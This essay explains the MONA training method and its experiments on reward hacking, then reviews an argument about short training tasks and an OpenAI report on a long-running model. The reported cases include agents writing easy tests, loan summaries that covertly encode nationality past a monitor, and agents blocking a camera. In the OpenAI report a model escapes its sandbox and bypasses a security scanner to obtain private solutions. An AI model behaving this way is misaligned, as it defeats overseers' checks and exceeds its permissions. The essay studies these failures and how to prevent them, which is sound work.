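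The essay suggests that a system could protect its own structure by rejecting any change that blurs the roles of its parts. One reader asked why developers would include such a rule when they are under strong pressure to improve the outcome. The reader thought cost was more likely to keep systems modular, since many different robots could share one vision network. Another reader of the Ought essay thought scarce human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome. That seems right for the reproduction, where the published numbers give a fairly clear target, but it helps much less with a thirty-year forecast.

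Supervising steps also leaves open how to train on the scores. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that if ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns a process that both looks good and earns a high final reward. For example, it can still write tests on day one that look acceptable but make the work on day ten easy.

### Rewarding one step at a time

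MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, removes the connection between early actions and later grades. Its name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to increase the expected value of

r_i + γ · r_{i+1} + γ² · r_{i+2} + …

where r_i is the reward at that step and γ discounts later ones. MONA trains it to increase only

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

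Here r^I is any immediate reward, which is often zero until the task ends. The approval, r^A, is an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training optimises only one step ahead, so any consideration of later effects has to come from the overseer.

Consider the tests that the agent writes on day one, with no discounting:

| Tests | Approval on day one | Reward on day ten | Total in ordinary training | Total in MONA |
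|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Very easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests and MONA favours the thorough ones, although both use the same overseer. MONA does this even if the overseer doesn't realise that easy tests are a way to cheat, as long as the overseer finds them slightly less useful.

The approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action. A critic can't supply it, because critics learn from later rewards and would give easy tests a high value if those tests led to high grades. Farquhar and colleagues note that this rule excludes labels like those of *Math-Shepherd*. The same reasoning excludes most other ways to calculate credit from results, including comparisons between attempts.

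They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether each test was valid and correct. Ordinary training led to simple tests and poor code that passed them. MONA earned less of the reward measured during training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

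In the second setting, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary training, the model did better than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, even though the rewritten text almost never triggered a monitor for mentions of it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as cash flow allowed, and changing the nationality made no difference.

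In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. So the penalty probably didn't teach the model not to mention nationality. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject.

Both of these tasks have only two steps. For longer ones, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. An agent trained to look one step ahead did the intended task, while agents trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

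Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the contrast from data that the original team had released and then replaced the perfect overseer with a trained one:

| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a trained overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. A longer run is needed to find out whether the agent would learn the task, the hack or both.

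### What the overseer has to foresee

Under MONA, an agent can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this is easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps. The agent also still benefits from making its current step look better than it is, so MONA does not stop it from padding its work to impress the overseer.

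In an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, Filan (2025) questioned whether MONA prevents easy tests as reliably as the first experiment suggests. A grader that checks only correctness would give easy and thorough tests the same score, so MONA would favour neither. Lindner replied that the model didn't start with a tendency to write trivial tests, and that the grading model probably favoured thorough ones even though its instructions covered only validity and correctness. The team hadn't run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. MONA therefore removes the incentive to write easy tests, but preventing them may also require a grader that scores them slightly lower.

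Filan also raised Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who forecasts the future can be misled by the forecast. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without noticing that the book would be propaganda for AI. Training then rewards the first step of a bad plan, even though it optimises only one step at a time.

Filan observed that this requires an overseer who predicts the good result but misses the bad way of getting it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high sales won't reward the plan for them, and one who understands how the book would achieve them won't approve it. Lindner agreed, but thought this combination unlikely when a person imagines the steps one by one. It is more likely with a prediction market, since some traders may realise that a trick will work and bid up the forecast without telling anyone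 why.

Farquhar and colleagues showed how easily this can happen in an experiment with the loan applications. They replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a second, frozen model make the loan decision. The summaries began to convey nationality again, because that improved the frozen model's decisions. The agent now benefited from influencing the other model instead of from helping its later self.

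The same restriction also **limits the system's abilities**. MONA won't reward a brilliant step if the overseer can't see why it's useful. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make it difficult or impossible to learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37 in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. Because today's systems are still limited, they don't recommend MONA for them and suggest better monitoring first.

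The loss may be smaller than the example implies. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for a step equals the value an expert would achieve after it, an agent that optimises approval perfectly does at least as well as the expert. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, said that the commentators didn't dismiss move 37 once they saw it, and that looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to understand a surprising opening. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to see how far it could surpass that player. Lindner expects agents trained with MONA to surpass their overseers in research too, because he finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to come up with one.

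On the two-week reproduction, an overseer could approve each of 40 subgoals instead of each of 2,000 turns. At 15 minutes per subgoal, that would take ten hours per attempt, less than half of the 22 hours estimated for grading a finished one. But the overseer would have to judge progress and feasibility, which the AI grader in OSWorld-Pro did much worse than people. Each subgoal would also contain about 50 turns, so the AI would have many chances to cheat within what MONA treats as one step.

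### Do short training tasks produce short-term goals?

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is the senior author of the MONA paper, thinks the length of training tasks also affects what a model will try to achieve. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, published in June 2026, he responded to the worry that developers might accidentally train AI systems to deceive people and seek power. He said developers won't run reinforcement learning on attempts that last a year, but perhaps on ones of "a week or a month at most". In his summary of the episode, Wiblin gives the limit as a week for now.

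Shah starts from that limit on length and assumes that a model will mostly learn aims that pay off within an attempt, such as taking any opportunity to get a high score by the end of the week. Taking over the world would help only with much longer-term and more ambitious aims. So Shah's default prediction is a model that seeks short-term reward, including by cheating, but doesn't seek lasting power.

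Shah doesn't say whether the limit refers to the agent's time or a person's, and the two differ because agents work faster than people. If an agent does 80 hours of skilled human work in ten hours, as assumed earlier for the reproduction, a week of continuous running amounts to about 34 working weeks for a person. Developers also have a commercial reason to lengthen training tasks if longer tasks produce better agents.

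The step from short rewards to short aims is the weakest part of the argument. Shah himself accepts that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and says that no argument rules this out. The MONA paper says that training that optimises only one step ahead can still produce behaviour that works over many steps, just as models trained to predict the next token write coherent paragraphs. The agents in *h1* solved longer chains than any they had trained on. None of this shows that aims carry over to longer tasks in the same way as skills, but it does show that the length of the training signal doesn't limit the length of the resulting behaviour.

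Even if the argument holds, it concerns only the most ambitious kind of power-seeking. An agent whose only goal is a high score this week could still break into a server to get it. If Shah's prediction is right, such behaviour is more likely, so the prediction gives little reassurance to people who run agents on their own systems.

### What happened when OpenAI used a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited group of staff use the model under monitoring, then paused access after it repeatedly acted outside its limits.

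In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the software meant to block outside access, and made the public submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

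In another case, the model found that other systems had already solved its problem and that their solutions were private. It tried to get these solutions from the evaluation system. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model then bypassed the scanner.

The attempt to obtain private solutions is a clear example of cheating on the result. The public submission is harder to classify because the model had two conflicting instructions, and OpenAI doesn't report that breaking the restriction earned it a higher score. OpenAI also doesn't say how it trained the model, so neither incident shows which reward, if any, taught it this behaviour. But training that rewards a model for persisting after failed commands could plausibly also encourage it to keep trying to get past a security barrier.

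OpenAI's earlier tests missed these problems because those tests were designed for models that worked for shorter periods and usually stopped at such barriers. Many of its controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a harmful sequence of actions that each looked acceptable.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the work to alert the user. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. One of them was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. In the several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

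A monitor like this becomes less trustworthy if developers also use its verdicts as a reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary reinforcement learning against a monitor can teach an agent to evade detection instead of stopping the unwanted behaviour. METR reports that OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, to reduce the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared the misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to hide it.

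OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the long-running model to remember them better. It reports that this kept the model aligned for longer, but gives no figures and doesn't describe the method. The result suggests that some misbehaviour on long tasks comes from losing track of an instruction, which developers can address without changing how they reward the outcome. Forgetting can't explain the attempt to get the private solutions, though, because the model wrote that it was working around the scanner.
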